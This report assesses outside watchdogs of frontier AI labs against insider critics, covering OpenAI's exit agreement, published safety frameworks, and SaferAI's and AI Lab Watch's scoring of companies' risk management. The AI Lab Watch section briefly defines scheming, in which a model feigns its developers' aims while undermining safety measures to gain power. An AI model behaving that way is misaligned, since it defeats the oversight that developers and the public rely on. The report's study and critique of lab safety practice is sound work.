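# Outside watchdogs of frontier AI labs and whether they can replace insider critics

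## What insider critics contribute, and the projects that began outside

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers who study the dangers of these models worry that people could use them to develop biological weapons or attack computer networks, and that future systems could escape human control. Many of these researchers work for the labs. Zach Stein-Perlman noted in *AI Lab Watch* in July 2024 that they hope to do useful work directly or to strengthen a company they regard as relatively responsible.

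Taking a job at an AI lab changes what a person can say about the company in public. Employees owe their employer confidentiality, and part of their pay is often a stake in the firm. If people who worry about AI risk join the labs and stop criticising them in public, can outsiders do the same work? Since 2024 a few small projects have graded and documented the labs' safety conduct without routine access to internal information. Answering the question means comparing the work of these outside watchdogs with that of insider critics, the current or former employees who use knowledge gained inside a lab to question how it handles safety.

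An insider critic can reveal facts that nobody outside the company knows and say which of its public claims mislead. Such a critic can also speak to the press and lawmakers with first-hand authority, and argue for change within the company. This four-part division is original to this report. Later sections assess the outside projects against each part, because an outsider may do one of these things well and another not at all.

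### What insiders did in practice

OpenAI's exit agreement is a clear case of hidden facts being revealed. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, wrote that she had seen the agreement, which the company put before departing staff, and that it barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely worth millions of dollars.

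Outsiders had almost no way of discovering this. Windows Central remarked that little information was available to explain why several employees had just left. The agreement forbade the people who knew about it from mentioning it, so it was hard to establish even that a gag existed.

It took people with inside knowledge and a journalist to make the matter public. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, at a cost that TIME put at about $2 million in equity. Someone also leaked company documents to Vox, and Piper published their contents. OpenAI gave way within a week. On 23 May it confirmed that it was releasing most former employees from the non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), and it told them that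 it would not cancel their vested equity. Bloomberg also reported that employees had been raising concerns since Vox's first story, so it is hard to tell how much of the pressure came from the press and how much from OpenAI's staff.

The leaked papers also cast doubt on a public claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He had responded to the first story by writing that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have" about the provision that threatened to do so, in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. A few days later Vox obtained documents that carried his signature and those of other senior executives, and Gizmodo took them to suggest that he did know. A signature does not prove that the signatory read or remembered every clause, so the papers weaken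 Altman's account without refuting it. But outsiders could not have begun to assess his account without them. Outsiders can catch a misleading claim unaided when it conflicts with something else the company has published, but when the contrary evidence is in the company's files, they depend on someone with access to them.

First-hand authority can matter even when the speaker discloses very little. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI dangers without reprisal. They argued that the labs have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the accompanying allegations were thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in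 its Bing search engine without proper testing, and Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that agreements signed as a condition of employment may have prevented the signatories from saying more, but people still listened to them because of where they had worked.

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Fortune, 2025). The brief accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, wrote in an added declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of company practices. There is reason for some caution, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and the brief is advocacy. But a judge or legislative committee can question Markov about what he saw and heard, which is evidence that someone who has only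 read OpenAI's published documents cannot give.

Arguments inside a company leave few public traces, so their effect is hard for outsiders to judge. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research team on controlling very capable AI, said on leaving in May 2024 that he had disagreed with the company's leaders over security and monitoring, and that "shiny products" had come before safety. The public learned of those disagreements because he left and chose to talk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, says the company reprimanded him for sharing with the board a memo that criticised its security, and later fired him. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information.

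Employees occasionally take such a dispute public while still employed. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a three-person policy nonprofit, accused OpenAI of using intimidation against its critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and called saying so "possibly a risk to my whole career" (Fortune, 2025).

Outsiders can't take part in these internal arguments, but they can apply pressure and help the people who do take part. In July 2024, for example, Stein-Perlman wrote a post about safety consultations for lab employees. Outsiders also don't risk unsold equity or a job at the lab when they criticise it, but their freedom to criticise has limits. OpenAI subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, who directs the watchdog group the Midas Project, and Johnston discussed the experience in the Future of Life Institute's *Why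 OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*.

### What an outsider can see

Outside watchdogs work mostly from documents the companies publish. The most important is the safety framework, a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) describes these documents as risk management policies for developing and deploying frontier systems. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework.

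In a framework, a company usually names a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which stronger safeguards must apply, and describes those safeguards. For example, a company might write that if tests show a model giving real help to an amateur who wants to make a biological weapon, it will tighten security around the model and add filters against misuse before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists other elements that recur across companies, including conditions for halting development, a testing schedule, and an intention to test hard enough that the results do not understate what the model can do. Companies also describe who will oversee the policy and how they will revise it.

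Most of these documents stem from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where AI companies from around the world agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the resulting frameworks, from large firms such as Microsoft and Amazon to smaller developers such as Magic and Cohere. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before the summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies with a framework.

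A framework records what a company intends, and Stelling and colleagues note as a limitation of their work that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. A company may break a promise without anyone outside noticing. It may also take precautions that it never writes down, in which case a reader of its framework will judge it too harshly.

The system card, also called a model card, partly closes this gap. A company publishes this report with a model to describe the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards it put in place. An outsider can compare the card with the framework and ask whether the company ran the promised tests and whether the results called for stronger safeguards. But the company chooses what the card includes, and it tends to publish the card at release, when its staff may already have been using the model for some time.

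Until recently all of this was voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers their internal use of models, and to follow it. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that the legal definition of a violation remains unclear. According to the Longterm Wiki, SB 53 also requires developers to report incidents and protects whistleblowers, so the same law gives outsiders a document to check and insiders some protection. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project tried to use the law in February 2026, alleging that OpenAI had released a model in breach of its framework. OpenAI disputed that reading.

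The European Union's AI Act places obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU AI Office, the regulator in Brussels, a framework that meets set criteria. This helps watchdogs less than SB 53 does, because a document given to a regulator does not automatically reach the public.

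Frameworks and system cards cover models and their risks, so neither would have exposed the 2024 exit agreement, which was an employment matter. A watchdog can ask companies about such matters directly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, draws on a company survey that includes questions about whistleblower protections. The answers depend on what each company is willing to disclose.

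### The four main projects

AI Lab Watch, the oldest of the main outside projects, went online seventeen days before Vox's story about OpenAI. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), Stein-Perlman described it as unincorporated, unfunded and unaffiliated with any organisation, with no staff besides himself. The following year he rebuilt its scorecard from scratch (*I made a new safety scorecard*, 2025) and began a companion site on companies' tests for dangerous capabilities.

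The other three projects come from institutions. SaferAI is a French nonprofit whose main funders in 2024 were Founders Pledge, itself a nonprofit, and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, publishes the AI Safety Index, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, both American watchdog groups, jointly released The OpenAI Files, a collection of concerns about a single company. Unlike the other projects, it relies heavily on what insiders had already said. Nolan (2025) listed its materials as legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts.

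The founders of these outside projects did not set out to replace insider critics. Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, told Chow that its ratings were meant "to fill a hole" while governments made no assessments of their own. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said in *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024) that the aim was to show the public where the labs stand on safety. Johnston has applied tactics from animal rights campaigns, in which small groups use publicity against much larger companies. A project may therefore meet its own goals and still leave much of an insider's work undone.

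| Project | Who runs it | Began | Evidence | Output | Still active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman, alone | 30 April 2024 | Public information on what labs do; later also their published model tests | Scorecard, blog and companion site | Unclear; latest known post June 2025 |
| SaferAI's ratings | SaferAI, founded by Siméon Campos | 2 October 2024 | Public information on risk management, chiefly safety frameworks | Numerical ratings and a detailed study | Active in 2025; no later assessment known |
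| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, with an expert panel | Late 2024 | Public documents and a company survey | Letter grades and recommendations | Yes; fourth edition July 2026 |
| The OpenAI Files | The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project | 18 June 2025 | Legal documents, press reports and insider accounts | Compiled record, without grades | Latest known version June 2025; the Midas Project was active in February 2026 |

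Other groups have done similar work on a smaller scale or only once. For example, a team at UC Berkeley published an assessment of several labs' risk management in April 2026, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

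## Rating published safety frameworks: SaferAI

Published safety frameworks are hard to judge because each company uses its own vocabulary and mixes firm promises with statements of what it hopes to do or may decide later. SaferAI rates them on many narrow criteria. In a paper from December 2025, revised in March 2026, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they published the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can check any score they doubt.

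### How the marking works

The criteria come from an earlier paper by SaferAI founder Siméon Campos and others, who adapted risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI groups the criteria into four equally weighted dimensions.

SaferAI rates risk identification by whether a company covers the dangers researchers already recognise, searches for dangers nobody has listed yet, and works out step by step how a model could contribute to harm.

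Risk analysis and evaluation concerns how much risk the company will accept. The company should state that amount, called its risk tolerance, and turn it into pairs of measurements. Each pair has a measure of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, and a measure of protection, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses. If the danger measure reaches a set level, the protection measure must reach a set level too. A company that can't reach the required level of protection should pause development or release until it can.

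Risk treatment concerns safeguards, including security against model theft, filters and monitoring against misuse, and evidence that a very capable model will not cause harm of its own accord. Risk governance concerns who makes the final decisions, who can challenge them, who audits the company and what it tells outsiders.

Each criterion has a checklist, and the scorers choose among seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A company gets 0% if it never mentions the subject and 10% if it barely acknowledges it. A mark of 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the bottom because the scorers thought that distinguishing no effort from minimal effort required more precision than distinguishing between two middling efforts. They then average the marks, weighting each criterion by how important they consider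 it.

"We will" scores higher than "we may consider", because one purpose of a framework is to settle what the company will do before a danger appears. Google DeepMind lost marks in this way during the study. It wrote in version 2.0 of its framework that it "will" update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use, but in version 3.0 that it "may" do so if necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" between the February and August 2025 versions of its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Someone who marks both versions against the same checklist is much more likely than a casual reader to notice a changed verb.

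One researcher gave the first marks in three of the dimensions, and another gave them in governance. Two others then reviewed every mark for consistency across companies, and the team revised the marks until few disagreements remained. This is a serious check, but its weakness is that the reviewers started from a colleague's marks, so no two people marked any criterion independently.

### From a quotation to a total

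To meet SaferAI's first criterion on risk tolerance, for example, a company must define, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area its framework covers. It could name a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

xAI writes that it focuses on requests that could foreseeably lead to a catastrophe involving weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It sets the bar at "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages". The scorers pointed out that xAI never calls this a risk tolerance, but they accepted it as one and rewarded its precision. They also pointed out that xAI covers a second area, loss of control over AI systems, and sets no tolerance for it. They gave the company 50%.

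xAI then scored 0% on two stricter criteria, under which a company must attach a probability to the harm. It had written only of a "non-trivial" risk, without defining the term. The three marks count equally, so they average 17%. That average makes up 80% of the score for setting a risk tolerance. The remaining 20% depends on whether the company consulted the public or regulators and whether it justified any departure from other industries' norms, and here xAI scored nothing. Its score for setting a tolerance is therefore 13%. This counts for 35% of the risk analysis dimension, which in turn counts for a quarter of the total. By the end of this chain, the original 50% has added about 1.2 percentage points to xAI's overall score of 16%.

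Other scorers might have marked the passage differently. Anthropic got 25% on the same criterion. It said it would keep risks below "acceptable levels" without defining them, but the scorers gave it some credit because its capability thresholds imply a tolerance. One threshold is a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A stricter scorer might give no credit for an implicit tolerance, while a more generous one might find the threshold as informative as xAI's figures. Lowering xAI's mark from 50% to 25% would reduce its total by only about 0.6 points, so a single disputed mark hardly matters, but consistent generosity or severity across dozens of criteria would matter much more.

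### The scores

Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 50% in any dimension.

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
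| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Peer ceiling | 51% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% |

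It is too harsh to read these figures as failing school grades, because Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark, drawn from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. Anthropic's 34% means that, by SaferAI's weights, its framework goes about a third of the way to that benchmark, not that the company has a third of its risks under control.

The individual marks are more useful than the totals because they show particular gaps. Nine of the twelve companies scored 50% or more on describing how they decide whether to release a model, but none scored above 10% on searching for unknown risks. OpenAI had promised a dedicated effort to find such risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework but later removed that commitment. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards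 against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them. All twelve scored 0% on promising to let external evaluators, the outside organisations that test models with a company's permission, report their findings without interference.

The scorers also found escape clauses. In the version they scored, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor built equally dangerous models without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a harmful scenario. A company that keeps to fixed thresholds while its rivals ignore theirs may fall behind without making anyone safer, so there is a case for such clauses. But they also let companies cite a rival's lower standards as a reason to lower their own. Outsiders can find this problem without an inside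 source because the companies have published the clauses.

### What the peer ceiling shows

A company that matched the highest mark any company earned on each of the 65 criteria would score 51% under the normal weights, nearly three times the median. Stelling and colleagues call this score the peer ceiling. It is a partial answer to companies that might object that no AI developer could meet a benchmark built for nuclear power stations.

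On risk tolerance, for example, this company would get Meta's 75% for naming the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk. It would get 10% for a first attempt at adding probabilities and 0% for a fully numerical tolerance, which nobody has published. Its average on the three criteria would be 28%, compared with xAI's 17%.

The ceiling is highest in governance, at 75%, although the median company scores only 20% there. Anthropic has an executive responsible for its framework, OpenAI has a board committee for safety, and G42 has a risk committee of senior managers. Other companies could copy these arrangements, which have long histories in banking and other industries. The ceiling in risk analysis is only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may have little to copy here because methods for measuring and limiting the risks of advanced AI may not yet exist.

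The ceiling is good evidence that companies are willing to publish stronger commitments, since each commitment already appears in some company's framework, but it is weaker evidence that one company could carry them all out. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside the five that the paper treats as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). These five may have something to learn from smaller developers, but a developer whose models never reach a dangerous threshold will never have to pay for the safeguards it promised at that threshold, so it has less reason to limit its promises.

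### Why SaferAI stopped counting other documents

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, covered six companies and drew on all public documents, including system cards and published research. Chow reported that the researchers assessed the companies' red teaming (technical efforts to find flaws in a model) and their plans for anticipating and reducing risk. xAI scored 0 out of 5. Meta and Mistral AI also received "very weak" ratings, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received "weak" ones, and Anthropic scored highest.

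Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that by July 2025 SaferAI was rating only frameworks, using 65 criteria. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes SaferAI's ratings page, which gives Anthropic 35% and the combined best practices 53%, close to the figures in the later paper. These scores are not comparable with those from the first edition because SaferAI had changed both the evidence and the scale.

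Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the narrower scope. First, a framework is a formal commitment to continuing practice, whereas a system card or research paper may describe something the company did once. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended testing for unknown dangers in a 2022 research paper, but its framework does not mention the practice, so the scorers could not tell whether Anthropic still did it or had abandoned it as an experiment. Second, large companies publish far more than small ones, so counting those other documents could give them an unfair advantage. Third, system cards vary so much in detail, even between models from the same company, that scoring them consistently would be hard.

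These are sensible reasons if the aim is to compare promises, but SaferAI left out some of the best public evidence of what companies actually do when it excluded system cards. A company could publish a strong framework and then a system card with little detail without lowering its score.

Rating one kind of document also means a single revision can make a score obsolete. SaferAI marked version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which differs substantially and no longer includes a promise to pause unilaterally. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's main justification is a collective action problem, in which the level of catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does. Anthropic's mark for its old pause policy was 50%,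 worth about 1.6 points of its total, and it led OpenAI by one point. If that mark fell to zero and nothing else changed, Anthropic would lose first place. Gains elsewhere in the new policy could offset the loss, so the old score is a poor guide to the new document.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The institute still found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. SaferAI had found the same three weaknesses in earlier versions, which suggests that its criticisms have stayed relevant longer than its scores.

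### Good documents and good practice

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company could earn a high mark for defining a capability threshold clearly, even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. It could also promise an outside audit and choose an auditor without the necessary skill or independence. Anthropic scored 75% for external audit although it had limited the review to whether it followed its procedures, not whether they worked. To judge quality, the scorers would need internal documents and data on how well the safeguards perform, most of which insider critics have and outside watchdogs lack.

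The scorers take each framework at face value, so they also miss broken promises, such as xAI's release of Grok 4 without the model card it had promised, and precautions that a company never wrote down. They defend leaving out unwritten precautions by saying they chose practices that companies ought to document publicly. Detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but the scorers consider that exposure part of the accountability a framework should create.

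This reply is a convincing defence of what SaferAI measures. The public can't hold a company to precautions it keeps secret, so a low mark is fair on that count. The reply is less convincing when readers treat the ratings as a ranking of how safely companies behave. xAI scored 0% for its security measures because it wrote only that it had "appropriate information security standards". Its security may be as poor as that score suggests, or xAI may prefer not to describe it. The authors admit that nobody outside the companies can distinguish such cases without independent audits.

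One criterion gives companies marks for clear whistleblowing procedures and a culture in which employees speak up when the company breaks its own policy. Anthropic scored 90%, partly because it promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less in the paper's appendix. OpenAI was among them because it mentioned a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate.

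If SaferAI had applied this criterion to OpenAI in early 2024, while the secret exit agreement was still in use, a framework that didn't cover the subject would have earned a low mark. A company with no such agreement would also have earned a low mark for the same omission. The mark would have given outsiders a reason to ask questions, but no evidence of a gag. It would also have been easy to overlook, since even a perfect mark on this criterion adds less than one percentage point to a company's total.

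### SaferAI's part in G42's framework

G42, a technology group based in the United Arab Emirates, came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework and then rated it against criteria from its own researchers. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's contribution beside the results and again in their summary of G42, but this does not remove the conflict of interest.

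This could have raised the score even without deliberate favouritism, because people who know the criteria tend to include what the criteria reward. G42 has the highest mark of any company for its management risk committee, its external audits and its description of how secure a model must be at each level of capability. The published text doesn't show whether the advice led G42 to adopt these practices or only improved the drafting. In the first case, its high rank reflects a real improvement. In the second, it shows that a company can climb the table with help from someone who knows the marking scheme.

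The conflict has little effect on the peer ceiling. Using the marks and weights in the appendix, leaving out G42 lowers the ceiling by only about one and a half points, because other companies match or nearly match most of G42's best marks. G42's third place is more open to question. The scorers published the quotations behind each mark, so a sceptic could mark the framework again, and a second opinion from researchers with no tie to the company would be useful.

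The paper also contains some inconsistencies. Anthropic's total is 34% in the main results and 35% in the appendix, and the peer ceiling is 51% and 52% respectively. Meta trails OpenAI in risk analysis by 27% to 28% in the main results but leads by 30% to 25% in the appendix. G42's mark for internal audit appears as 10%, 25% and 50% in different places. The summary of Google DeepMind still praises three named councils that the company had removed from its newer framework. Some of these discrepancies probably come from different rounds of scoring. They don't change the broad picture, in which Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead of most companies and Cohere is near the bottom, but they do mean that a gap of one or two points between neighbours carries little information.

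### A rubric based on broader judgments

In September 2024, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a different way to grade frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* sets out seven criteria, with 21 indicators that specify what a grader should examine. A framework gets a grade on each criterion, from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). The criteria are grouped under effectiveness, adherence and assurance. These cover, roughly, whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can confirm that it does.

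The first of these covers what SaferAI's scorers leave out. A grader assessing effectiveness has to decide whether a threshold is low enough and the safeguards are strong enough, whereas a SaferAI scorer mainly checks that the company has described them. But this relies much more on the grader's judgment. Stelling and colleagues object that a broad criterion such as "robustness" doesn't specify which practices would satisfy it. They expect a framework that scores well on their 65 criteria to also score well under a broader rubric. That is plausible but untested, because Alaga and his co-authors proposed their rubric but did not use it to grade any company.

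The two methods can also treat a serious weakness differently. SaferAI averages scores across dimensions, so strength in one can make up for failure in another. xAI scored only 5% for risk treatment and still tied overall with NVIDIA, which scored 14% there. Alaga and his co-authors suggest that graders who want to discourage low scores could multiply the results for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, so that a very low result on any one would pull down the whole grade. Multiplying seems closer to how safety works, since careful governance is of little use if the safeguards fail.

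Alaga and his co-authors wrote that companies should not "grade their own homework" and that governments should make the final judgment, with input from universities and civil society. They also expected the first version of any framework to be inadequate, because writing one is extremely difficult. On that view, a low grade is mainly a reason to revise the framework, and the most useful thing an outside grader can provide is a list of its specific faults.

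## Reading model reports and safety research: AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman relies on system cards and research papers for AI Lab Watch because he tracks what companies do about safety as well as what they promise. SaferAI's scorers exclude both sources. Stein-Perlman listed actions that labs could take to reduce extreme risks, then searched public sources for evidence of who was taking them. He called the first version a beta and asked readers for feedback. A rebuilt scorecard replaced it in May 2025, and its latest known scores date from 13 July 2025.

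### Seven categories and one total

On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman sorts his criteria into seven categories. He weights each by how important he thinks it is for safety and how much the available evidence can reveal.

Risk assessment counts most, and companies earn marks for it by testing their models for dangerous capabilities. These tests include uplift experiments, which measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task. Next comes scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining their safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman wants companies to prepare for this especially in internal deployment. Companies earn marks for research by publishing work on extreme risks and giving outside researchers deep access to their models.

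The other four categories cover misuse by people who reach a model through the company's servers, security against the most skilled hackers, openness about incidents and risks, and planning in case dangerous capabilities arrive soon.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
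| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
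| Total | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Anthropic's total is the sum of its marks, each multiplied by the weight beside it. In the order of the table, this gives 11.9 + 0.6 + 9.5 + 1.4 + 0.4 + 2.8 + 0.8, or about 27. Risk assessment and safety research account for more than three quarters of these points.

Weighting all seven categories equally would barely change the results, giving Anthropic 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. Swapping the weights of research and scheming would raise their scores to 32%, 24% and 20%. But a reader who cared only about preparation for more capable systems might count just scheming, security and planning. Keeping those categories' current relative weights puts Google DeepMind first with about 10%, Anthropic second with 5% and all the others, including OpenAI, at about 1%.

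Anthropic's lead therefore depends on giving substantial credit for the testing and research it already does. No company scored above 8% for scheming or security, so the marks in those two categories are low whatever weights are used.

### Disputes over the criteria and the numbers

The launch in 2024 drew detailed criticism, much of it from people who shared Stein-Perlman's worries. One commenter, whose organisation had co-sponsored an AI safety bill in California, thought the scorecard concentrated on AI systems escaping human control while claiming to cover extreme risks in general. A company could earn twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise very capable systems, as for red teaming. Companies also got credit for voluntary commitments they could easily break. The commenter thought the security scores put companies in the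 wrong order, because large technology companies have protected valuable data for much longer than Anthropic or OpenAI. The commenter concluded that the scorecard was too "quirky" to create social pressure.

Stein-Perlman thanked the commenter and partly agreed, but said he disputed some of the facts. The rebuilt scorecard addresses part of the complaint by giving scheming a separate category, with nearly twice the weight of misuse, so readers can see the emphasis and adjust for it.

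Another dispute concerned open weights. When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download and run the model, and the company can't monitor users or withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Critics objected that the first scorecard penalised all such releases, even though a company might have good reason to think the benefits exceeded the risks. Stein-Perlman accepted that the criteria were flawed and that parts of his site contradicted one another, but he didn't think a correction would change any lab's score.

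In the 2025 version, the misuse category still concerns access through a company's own servers. Meta and DeepSeek, which release weights, scored 0% in that category, but so did xAI and Microsoft. In July 2026, after the project ended, the French company Mistral made a similar objection to the Future of Life Institute's index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

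Readers of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), Stein-Perlman's announcement of the rebuilt version, questioned the percentages. He had written that he didn't "feel great about the numbers", and one reader asked why the site had so many of them. Another called it silly to score companies on guesswork and asked what 37% or 50% meant. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and conveyed real information. On the site, he calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and writes, "I endorse the words more than the numbers".

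The reader who asked about 37% raised a fair concern. SaferAI defines what earns 25% or 50%, which makes its marks easier to dispute than Stein-Perlman's. But each mark on his site opens to show the evidence behind it, and one of the site's designers defended the numbers as a way to find the interesting parts without reading a huge amount of prose. They work well for that, even if nobody can say exactly what 37% means.

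### One safety claim from start to finish

Stein-Perlman's most useful work was his written analysis. His companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis (AISafetyClaims.org), covers AI companies' tests for dangerous capabilities and the conclusions they draw from the results. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), he called it "approximately the only" analysis of its kind that he knew of. In June he set out the main findings in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025).

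His clearest case concerns OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* describes it as able to browse the web, run Python code and analyse files while it works through a problem. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI said that several of its tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of this, meaning close to the threshold but not past it.

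OpenAI supported the claim with results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI described the test as "reaching saturation", meaning it could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. The company's models matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three.

Such results seem to count against the claim that novices would not get meaningful help. If a model answers questions about laboratory problems better than an expert does, it might well help a novice. OpenAI could have argued that answering questions is much easier than guiding an untrained person through weeks of practical work, or that the tests left out the hardest steps in making a weapon. According to Stein-Perlman, it offered no explanation. It also didn't say which results would have changed its conclusion.

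OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly to this critique. Within about three months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. This fits Stein-Perlman's doubts but doesn't prove that OpenAI had misjudged o3, because the later models were more capable and OpenAI had warned that the threshold was near.

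Stein-Perlman found this gap by comparing OpenAI's conclusion with the evidence the company had published for it, without any leaked documents. Insider critics can identify misleading public claims, and here an outsider did part of that job. But he could show only that the claim lacked support. To learn whether it was false, he would have needed better test results or the reasoning of the OpenAI staff who made the decision.

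He found similar gaps at the other two leading labs. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help people past the main obstacles to making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended testing by experts but published results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic judged that its model Opus 4 might be dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards but that the smaller Sonnet 4 was not. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet was weaker than Opus, which doesn't show that Sonnet is safe.

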